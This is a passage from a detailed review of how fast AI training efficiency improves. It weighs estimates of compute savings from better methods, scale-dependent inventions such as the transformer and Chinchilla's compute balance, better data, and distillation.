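Another approach is to choose a capability level and track the least training compute developers needed to reach it over time. This measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Catch-up progress affects how quickly capabilities spread. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model has yet reached, and it affects how quickly the best models improve. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the goal is achievable and can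 train small models on the outputs of large ones.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, uses this approach for models released between 2023 and 2025. MIRI is a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute and release dates. The median line implied that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold per year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, implied a fall of nearly 60-fold per year.

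The line for a score can be very steep simply because the first model to reach that score was inefficient. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to score 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated training compute. The line for that score implies a saving of about 30,000-fold a year, but AI methods did not improve that much in a week. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 similarly came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounding a fivefold saving per month for a year gives a factor of 244 million.

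Such cases inflate the average more than the median. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model that used a lot of training compute, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The median is therefore the better summary, although each line is based on only a few models. Scher expected a 20-fold saving the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

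Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that the training compute needed for the same result fell tenfold a year, counting all training compute, including post-training, but Ho said this guess might change from day to day. The table shows the factor by which the compute needed fell each year.

| Source | What it measures | Saving per year | Interval |
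|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | METR time horizon | 3.5 | 2–37 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability on the ECI's scale | 6 | 1–50 (across Llama families) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%, for Scher's forecast of 20) |
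| Epoch AI, 2026 | Anson Ho's overall judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

These rates can be converted into shares by comparing them with the growth in training compute, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has been about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would then account for 41% of the growth in effective compute if they cut the compute needed threefold a year, 53% if they cut it sixfold, and 59% if they cut it tenfold. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 corresponds to a share between 30% and 71%. Past models therefore give good reason to think that both compute and method contributed substantially, but they do not show which contributed more.

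### Compute and date rise together

The estimates are so uncertain partly because newer models usually have both larger compute budgets and better methods. Suppose that capability on the 2025 study's scale rises by 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues found at the frontier, while compute grows exactly fivefold. If the Llama 2 family gives the right value for k, the extra compute adds 0.32 units and better methods must add the other 0.23, which is equivalent to a threefold saving in compute. If Llama 3.1 gives the right value, compute adds only 0.19 units and methods must add 0.36, equivalent to a 20-fold saving. Both accounts predict the same capability every year, so a longer record of the same trend would not help to choose between them.

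Economists call this an identification problem. Only models that depart from the trend can help solve it, such as a small model released late or several sizes of model built with one method. Ho and colleagues used families of models for this reason, but only three families had enough data. They also estimated k from all models together, ignoring dates, and found an annual saving at the frontier of 2.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This is probably too low, because it credits compute with some of the benefit of newer methods. When they fitted compute and date at the same time, the saving was 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40, which does not overlap the first.

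The single annual rate is also an assumption. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers could expect on six benchmarks from a given pretraining budget. Limits fitted to earlier models also fit later ones well on four of the six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. If better methods had reduced the compute needed for every task several-fold each year, all the limits should have risen, except where scores were already near their ceiling. Mertens and colleagues also found faster progress in mathematics. Over their sample period, improvements shared by the whole field had the same effect as using 11 times as much compute on a mathematics benchmark and 7.5 times as much on MMLU-Pro.

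### Better laboratories may choose different budgets

The time-augmented scaling law assumes that all models from the same date use equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories differ, and that they choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. Both help their models, but a researcher who cannot see the quality of the methods will attribute the whole advantage to data, and so overestimate the effect of data and underestimate how fast methods improve. The bias is reversed if a laboratory with a good method decides that it can win without a large dataset.

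Whitfill simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimated progress was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of data and the unseen quality of the method was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories differ.

The real bias may also be large. In controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from past models. Calculating the annual rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the study may have overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill also notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

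One such reason is that Ho and colleagues usually left out E, the part of the loss that more data cannot remove. Doubling the data for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens reduces the data penalty by about 22% but the total loss by less than 1%, using the corrected constants for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. An exponent fitted to the total loss will therefore be much smaller, even without selection bias. The effect of time will also shrink, so the ratio between the effects of time and data need not change much. Ho and colleagues report that including E made little difference to their estimated halving time. The ninefold figure is therefore weak evidence about the size of the bias, though Whitfill's general objection still holds.

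Anson Ho accepted that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", but still argues in the Epoch AI review that savings of several-fold a year are plausible, because different approaches all suggest fast progress, as do individual comparisons such as GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. Most of those approaches rely on public compute estimates and share the problem that Whitfill describes, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b is stronger evidence because the two models took similar amounts of training compute.

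Mertens and colleagues estimated efficiency separately for each major developer instead of assuming that all laboratories were equal. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. After allowing for differences between developers, shared progress still raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the model treats each developer's advantage as constant, so if a company improves its method and increases its budget at the same time, the effect of one can still be attributed to the other.

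### Compute missing from the record

Public figures for training compute usually cover only pretraining. Suppose an old model took 10^25 FLOP to train, and a new one with the same score took 10^24 for pretraining and another 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Counting only pretraining gives a tenfold saving, but the true saving is fivefold. Scher thought post-training took less than a tenth of the pretraining compute for most models in the MIRI analysis, too little to matter much, but Grok 4 was an exception. According to Epoch AI, there is too little public information on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend.

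Compute estimates often also omit the compute a larger model used to produce training data and the extra inference compute of models that reason at length before answering. Both omissions make newer methods look better. The 2024 study of pretraining loss leaves out both the benefits and the costs of post-training, so it may instead understate how much methods improved overall.

Even the figures for pretraining can be wrong, because companies often keep them secret and outsiders have to estimate them. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave savings as high as 200-fold a year because the compute estimates for a couple of models were wrong. Outsiders can also credit too much of the gain to compute if they overestimate the training compute of the newest models.

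## Do efficiency gains come from many inventions or from a few that grow with scale?

Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given result fell tenfold a year. At that rate, methods would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models use fairly similar algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 adds mixture of experts and newer versions of several components, but it is difficult to see how those could explain an improvement that large.

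Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. If a steady stream of inventions produced that gain, the compute savings from the well-known ones should multiply to about 22,000.

### Reversing one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or reverse one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues built a modern transformer and swapped older parts back in one at a time. They trained each version on web text and calculated how much extra compute each one needed to reach the same loss.

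Most of the changes saved little compute. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference. Transformers repeatedly rescale the numbers that pass between their layers. Doing this before each layer's main calculation instead of after it improved efficiency by 87%, and a later simplification of the rescaling added 9%. Stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser, needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW, the modern transformer's optimiser.

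The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older parts at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the modern version would have been 3.5 times as efficient as the retro one if the separate gains had multiplied, but the measured factor was only 1.3. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that each version was a package of parts that worked well together, so putting one old part into a modern design can do more damage than replacing the whole set.

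Even replacing an LSTM with the modern transformer reduced the compute needed in small training runs by a factor of only 6.3. For changes that are hard to test at that size, Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Byrnes thinks the tokeniser figure is too high, because it seems to come from using a tokeniser built for English on many languages. Even with that figure, all the gains multiply to about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

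### The LSTM and the transformer at different scales

Multiplying the gains in this way assumes that each gain is the same at every scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11 million. They tuned the learning rate equally carefully for each design. According to Ho, the training runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17.

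The curves for the modern and retro transformers were almost parallel, as were those for the two optimisers. The LSTM's curve was flatter than the transformer's. The transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, and the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match it. The transformer reached a loss of 4.4 with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and the LSTM needed 26 times as much. The factors of 7.9 and 29 given earlier come from a revision of the paper in November 2026. All these models were weak, since a loss of 4.4 is like choosing among about 80 equally likely tokens.

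The growing gap follows from the different slopes. Let L be the part of the loss that better training can remove, which means subtracting the unavoidable loss, set here at 1.9. The scaling curves of the old and new methods are

L1 = a1 × C^(−α1) and L2 = a2 × C^(−α2).

Suppose a developer spends C on the new method. To get the same loss, the old method needs an amount C′ such that

a1 × C′^(−α1) = a2 × C^(−α2).

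Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a1/a2)^(1/α1) × C^(α2/α1).

Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′/C = (a1/a2)^(1/α1) × C^(α2/α1 − 1).

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain in the formula grows without limit as compute increases.

Between the two measurements, compute rose 30-fold and the gain rose from 6.3 to 26, so the gain grows as compute raised to the power ln(26/6.3)/ln(30), or about 0.42. Gundlach and colleagues report an exponent of 0.094 for their transformer, which would put the LSTM's at about 0.066. The small difference between these two exponents multiplies the gain by 2.6 for every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of about 14,000.

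That number is very sensitive to errors in the two measured gains. If the first gain were 20% higher, at 7.6, and the second were lower by the same factor, at 22, the result at 10^23 FLOP would be about 2,300. Errors of the same size in the opposite directions would give about 82,000. The revised gains of 7.9 and 29 would give about 9,000 if they apply at the same two amounts of compute.

### From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's

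The other change whose value depends on scale is the switch to a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' rule favoured larger networks, while Hoffmann and colleagues' rule increases parameters and tokens equally. Besides the problem with learning-rate schedules, later researchers traced the error in the older rule to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' models, a fixed warm-up period at the start of training, and a parameter count that left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers.

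Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of this error without training any models. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss as correct and worked out the loss that each rule would produce. They then asked how little compute a well-balanced model would need to match one built by Kaplan's rule. Their formulas give these values:

| Training compute | Kaplan's rule: parameters, tokens | Chinchilla's rule: parameters, tokens | Gain |
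|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.7 million, 960 million | 10 million, 170 million | 2.6 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 270 million, 6.2 billion | 230 million, 7.3 billion | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 220 billion, 75 billion | 15 billion, 1.1 trillion | 7.3 |

At 10^19 FLOP, the two rules give almost the same model, so switching gains nothing. With more compute, Kaplan's rule produces networks that are too large for the amount of text they train on, and the waste grows. Byrnes thinks this partly explains why nobody corrected the rule until 2022. The error wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

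Gundlach and colleagues used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the gain from the new balance falls from 3.7 to about 2.4 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and from 7.3 to 3.9 at 10^23. The total gain since the LSTM would not change, because Gundlach and colleagues first compared the LSTM with a well-balanced transformer and then divided the gain between the new architecture and the new balance. A smaller gain from the balance therefore means a larger one from the architecture.

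### Adding up the gains

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which gave a total gain of 6,930-fold in the version they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer balanced by Kaplan's rule contributed a factor of 725, and switching to Chinchilla's rule contributed a factor of 3.7. Improvements that helped equally at all scales contributed a combined factor of 2.6, mostly from the assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts. The 6,930-fold total is about a third of the 22,000-fold gain they were trying to explain.

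The November 2026 revision cut the transformer's contribution from a factor of 725 to 352 and the total to 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the revised total. An earlier version attributed 91% of a 21,400-fold gain to them. The 21,400 figure covers progress up to 2025, so its closeness to 22,000 is a coincidence.

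The revision's sensitivity checks give much wider ranges, from 485 to 35,860 in one case and from 17 to 2.16 million in another, so the match with Ho and colleagues' estimate is weak evidence that the accounting is complete. The result also depends on the end point, which Gundlach and colleagues set at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP based on the trend among notable models. Chinchilla had already used about 45 times as much compute in 2022, and on the same curves the gain at that scale would be several times larger.

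Other estimates partly check the extrapolation at intermediate scales. For 2017, when the transformer appeared, the original transformer's curves implied a gain of about 91-fold over the LSTM. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 60-fold gain for this transition. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold from the training compute of the first transformers and earlier translation systems, which included convolutional networks as well as LSTMs. These estimates support a much larger gain than the 6.3-fold measured in the smallest runs, but they suggest that the extrapolation may be somewhat too steep.

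### Sorting inventions by how they respond to compute

Sanderson and colleagues called an invention compute-independent if it gives similar gains with small and large amounts of compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot with large amounts but helps little, or even does harm, with small ones.

They used published results to estimate a gain of 7 to 11 for mixture of experts and about 5 to 7 for sparse attention. Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on others, and the sparse version reduces computation by using only some of them. They classed both, and the transformer itself, as compute-dependent. The compute-independent inventions had smaller gains, about 1.7 each for layer normalisation (the rescaling step described above) and rotary encoding, a way of representing token positions.

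Josephson (2025), one of the study's co-authors, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent inventions have produced "perhaps ~99%" of past gains. Multiplying the study's estimates together and measuring the share on a logarithmic scale gives 86% to 89%, close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure. But gains do not always multiply, as the retro transformer showed, and both shares depend heavily on the gain from the transformer.

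The team also trained small models based on GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach a given loss by the number the modified one took. Besides sparse attention, they tried multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing parts of the attention calculation, and FlashAttention, which arranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory.

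| Invention | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse and multi-query attention harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one, which Sanderson and colleagues took as support for their classification. But neither gave a gain above 1, so the experiment did not show the large benefits supposed to appear with more compute. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent inventions fell by almost half in the larger model.

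The figure for sparse attention in the larger model is also doubtful. With sparse attention, that model's loss fell to 3.42, below the unmodified model's 3.54, so by the study's definition the gain should have been above 1. The larger model also used only about twice as much compute as the smaller one, because Sanderson and colleagues lacked the resources for larger runs. Two points so close together are weak evidence of what happens over many tenfold increases in compute. The experiment shows that measured gains can change with model size, but it does not establish which inventions belong in which group.

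### A yearly gain without a new method

If an invention's gain grows with scale, measured progress can continue for years after the invention. Suppose, in an example similar to one from Byrnes, that a transformer is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM with the compute available in 2018 and 100 times as efficient with the compute available in 2025. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing except the size of their training runs. Relative to the LSTM, their method's efficiency still rises tenfold over the seven years, or 39% a year.

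More generally, if the gain grows as C^s and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the measured gain grows by a factor of g^s each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect for a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, whose training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. The models' efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against a transformer without mixture of experts. In the second case, they assume that the gain stays at 2. Davidson's two calculations differ for a related reason.

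Forethought, a research organisation, used the original version's curves to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the smaller gain comes from the one-time switch to the transformer, so progress after that would have been far slower. The 155-fold figure is uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues mention a gain of only 20-fold at the same scale in their text. On either figure, developers with small budgets have gained much less from new methods than those with large budgets.

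It is less clear how far this effect distorts studies of past models. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018 with different dates and amounts of compute, so a statistical fit should in principle show no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. This holds if the fit has the correct slope for transformers. But a fit that uses one slope for both LSTMs and transformers will tend to underestimate how much transformers gain from compute. Since later models usually use more compute, the fit will attribute part of their improvement to the passage of time.

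In his reply to the findings, Ho accepts that this may have happened. He writes that the statistical studies mostly assume that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, while studies that track the least compute needed to reach a given score have too little good data to detect whether they do. Ho and colleagues' formulas with varying exponents did about as well as their preferred one, so the historical record is compatible with both explanations, which is why the experiments matter so much.

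### Can small experiments support such a large extrapolation?

Ho mainly objects that Gundlach and colleagues use runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23 FLOP, five orders of magnitude more. The difference between the slopes might change with scale. The LSTM extrapolation is even longer, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP. The original version of the paper also fitted its curves only to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, so the LSTM's slope was estimated from about a tenfold range of compute.

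The same limitation applies to the finding that other improvements do not grow with scale. The modern and retro transformers had nearly parallel curves in small runs, but the curves could separate in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues also tested most of the later changes together, so a change that becomes more useful with scale could have cancelled out one that becomes less useful.

Tuning is another source of error. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. An LSTM would need about eight times as much compute to improve that much, given the slope estimated above, so one setting can matter more than the difference between the LSTM and the transformer in the smallest runs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues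 found very little research on scaling LSTMs. They could not search for the best settings at every size, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

Ho still gives the result considerable weight, partly because researchers already had evidence that some architectures scale better than others. Forethought argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale. They treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but later studies found that its advantage grows with compute. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and another a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates differ, but either would make mixture of experts another major scale-dependent innovation. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the revised total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000.

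### What the accounting leaves out

The ablations covered only a few inventions. A commenter on Byrnes's post lists many others used in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models, and estimates that the field has produced more than 40. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, may double efficiency by itself. If 34 untested changes each improved efficiency by 10% and the gains multiplied, together they would improve it by a factor of about 26. The combined gain may be smaller, since the retro transformer's separate gains overlapped heavily.

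One of the paper's co-authors replied that the paper aimed to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate, which ends in the first half of 2023, and that many of the listed inventions came later. This answers the complaint about the paper's accounting but doesn't show whether progress since 2023 has followed the same pattern.

Byrnes roughly estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's rule, improvements to the core training method since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Byrnes allows a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied and 2 for those they did not. Byrnes first guessed three- to fivefold, then raised the figure after readers pointed out omissions. The estimate excludes better data, post-training and techniques that let models handle longer texts.

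As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. Both models are transformers, so the switch from the LSTM cannot explain any of the reduction. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better core methods by 5, better use of the hardware by 2.5 and better data by 8. Byrnes chose these factors to show that the estimate was plausible and did not measure them separately, so any other set that multiplies to 600 would fit equally well.

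The experiments also measured only pretraining loss, so they left out post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably benefits from scale, because a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reinforce its successes, and small models often improve less before levelling off. But Forethought knows of no study that measures how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute, and considers the evidence inconclusive.

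For pretraining loss up to 2023, the evidence favours the view that efficiency gains came from a few innovations whose benefits grew with scale, rather than from many equally important ones that accumulated steadily. This explanation is less convincing for recent progress in what finished models can do. Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 although training compute grew little. Innovations that become more valuable only as compute grows cannot easily explain this, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

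## How much of the gain comes from better data?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that much of what people call algorithmic progress, the gain that remains after accounting for compute, is progress in data. Developers used to train mostly on barely filtered web pages. They now use carefully filtered text, text written by other models, and questions and worked answers from doctors, scientists and other paid experts.

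Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba. The two have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. However, Qwen3 was trained on more data as well as better data, so some of its advantage comes from extra compute. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that produce training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion. Those revenues show how much laboratories value data, but they don't measure how much it improves their models.

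Millidge acknowledges that the rest of the argument relies on experience. For example, Millidge expects that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's kind of data would do much worse on every benchmark, but probably nobody has trained one. To settle the question, Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

### Data that resembles the test

Millidge thinks better data is mostly data closer to the tasks people care about, including the benchmarks. Qwen3 was trained on vast numbers of mathematics problems, programs and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about old, obscure forum posts, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

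In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, there was no significant difference between newer and older models. Giving the practice material to only some of the older models recreated the original gap.

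Leaked test answers probably don't explain the gap. On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no clear lead until the questions were rewritten in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The practice also took very little compute compared with pretraining, so a newer model can appear to save a lot of pretraining compute on MMLU when a short period of practice would bring an older model up to the same score. This supports Millidge's claim that data explains much of the improvement, but it also suggests that some of it is narrower than the scores make it look.

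### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had suggested. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes cover architecture, optimiser and other training settings, and range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

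Patel and Han measured performance with OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because pretraining loss on a single collection of text would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled it. They trained models with five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each recipe, dataset and budget, they tried several ways of dividing the compute between parameters and tokens and kept the best. They calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or dataset needed to match the score of the 2019 one. At 10^19 FLOP, the gain was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for recipes.

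Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset once each with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A formula that added a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% came from interactions between recipes and datasets and from noise. They concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, so a developer doesn't need a particular new recipe to benefit from better data.

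The gains look less independent when measured in compute. The separate gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from the recipe multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and dataset, improving the data first contributes a factor of 12 and leaves 1.25 for the recipe, while improving the recipe first contributes 3.7 and leaves 4 for the data. On a logarithmic scale, data's share of the joint gain is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second.

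The gain from data also depends on the test. Models trained on The Pile scored lower on OLMES than models trained on OpenWebText, an older dataset. Patel and Han think this is because The Pile includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. They expect a coding test would give very different results.

Patel and Han may have underestimated the gain from recipes. They mainly tuned the learning rate and chose recipes that seemed representative of each year, which may not have been the best. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where the data stays fixed, Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year. Over six years, that would be about a 17-fold improvement, more than the gain Patel and Han found from data. Some speedrun tricks probably work only in small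 models, so 17-fold may overstate general progress.

### Would data matter as much in larger models?

Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in larger models. A small network can learn only a limited amount, so poor text takes up capacity it needs for better text. A large network has more capacity and may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a long training run may have to repeat it dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using a larger, less filtered dataset. Chinchilla took about 59,000 times as much compute to train as Patel and Han's largest models.

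Patel and Han also think that research on architecture and training mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable, and chips can run out of memory. An invention that prevents a run of 10^25 FLOP from failing may save no compute at 10^19 FLOP. For this reason, they reject the view that most progress between 2019 and 2024 was just better data engineering.

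Some evidence suggests that data still matters in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes Nvidia's training runs with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which took nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. With the same compute, the average score on ten tasks was 60.1 with Nvidia's dataset, 57.0 with one called DCLM and 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The gap of about 7 points between the best and worst datasets was larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper examines. But all three datasets are recent, so the comparison does not show how much data has improved since 2019.

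Better data is a weaker explanation for gains in pretraining loss than for gains on benchmarks. Byrnes argues in a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improving the training data only slightly reduces loss on a fixed set of texts. If so, better data cannot explain most of the nearly threefold annual reduction in the compute needed that Ho and colleagues found in 2024, because they measured loss on fixed texts. It could still explain much of the faster progress on benchmarks.

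### Distillation and the compute it leaves out

In distillation, a small "student" model can learn to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to all possible tokens, instead of learning only from the token that appeared in the text. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence with a word missing after "the beginning of a beautiful". BERT gives a high probability to "day" and "life", but also some to "future" and "story", so the student learns about several plausible words from one sentence.

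DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the version of BERT it was trained to imitate. It scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, while BERT scored 79.5. Training took about 90 hours on eight chips. Sanh and colleagues started DistilBERT from a copy of every second layer of BERT, and starting from random values instead lowered its score by 3.7 points. The score fell by 3.0 points without the part of training that matched BERT's probabilities, but by only 0.3 without the ordinary objective of predicting hidden words.

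Epoch AI's figure that DistilBERT took 3% of BERT's training compute may come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. Sanh and colleagues compare DistilBERT's training compute only with RoBERTa's. RoBERTa was trained on 1,024 chips for a day, and DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours are 2.9% of that.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out what a full count would include. Using the usual approximation of 2N operations for a network to process a token, and 6N to train on it, their formula becomes

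C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T.

The student has N_S parameters and trains on D_S tokens, and the teacher has N_T parameters and trained on D_T tokens. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's text, and to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, and a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 20 billion. Suppose also that an ordinary model would need 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to match the student.

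| Compute included | Total | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 10 |
| Also running the teacher | 5.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.3 |
| Also training the teacher | 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.1 |

The same student looks ten times as efficient as the ordinary model on the narrowest count and a tenth as efficient on the widest.

Busbridge and colleagues tested distillation with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. For the same total compute, including the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave a better model of a given size. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, such as teaching many students. Even then, ordinary training matched distillation when the student's compute budget was large enough. A better teacher could also produce a worse student, because its outputs were too hard for the student to imitate.

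Distillation does more to spread existing capabilities than to create new ones. Epoch AI notes that it can make a capability cheaper to reproduce without giving developers capabilities beyond those of their largest models. However, Busbridge and colleagues found that some student models outperformed their teachers, so the teacher's ability is not a strict limit.

Byrnes thinks distillation is mostly why it costs less to run a model at a given level of performance. A commenter objected that distillation should bring only a one-time gain. Byrnes replied that the large models used for distillation keep improving, so developers can reach the same score with ever smaller models. If he is right, part of the apparent yearly progress in small models comes from the growing compute spent on large ones.

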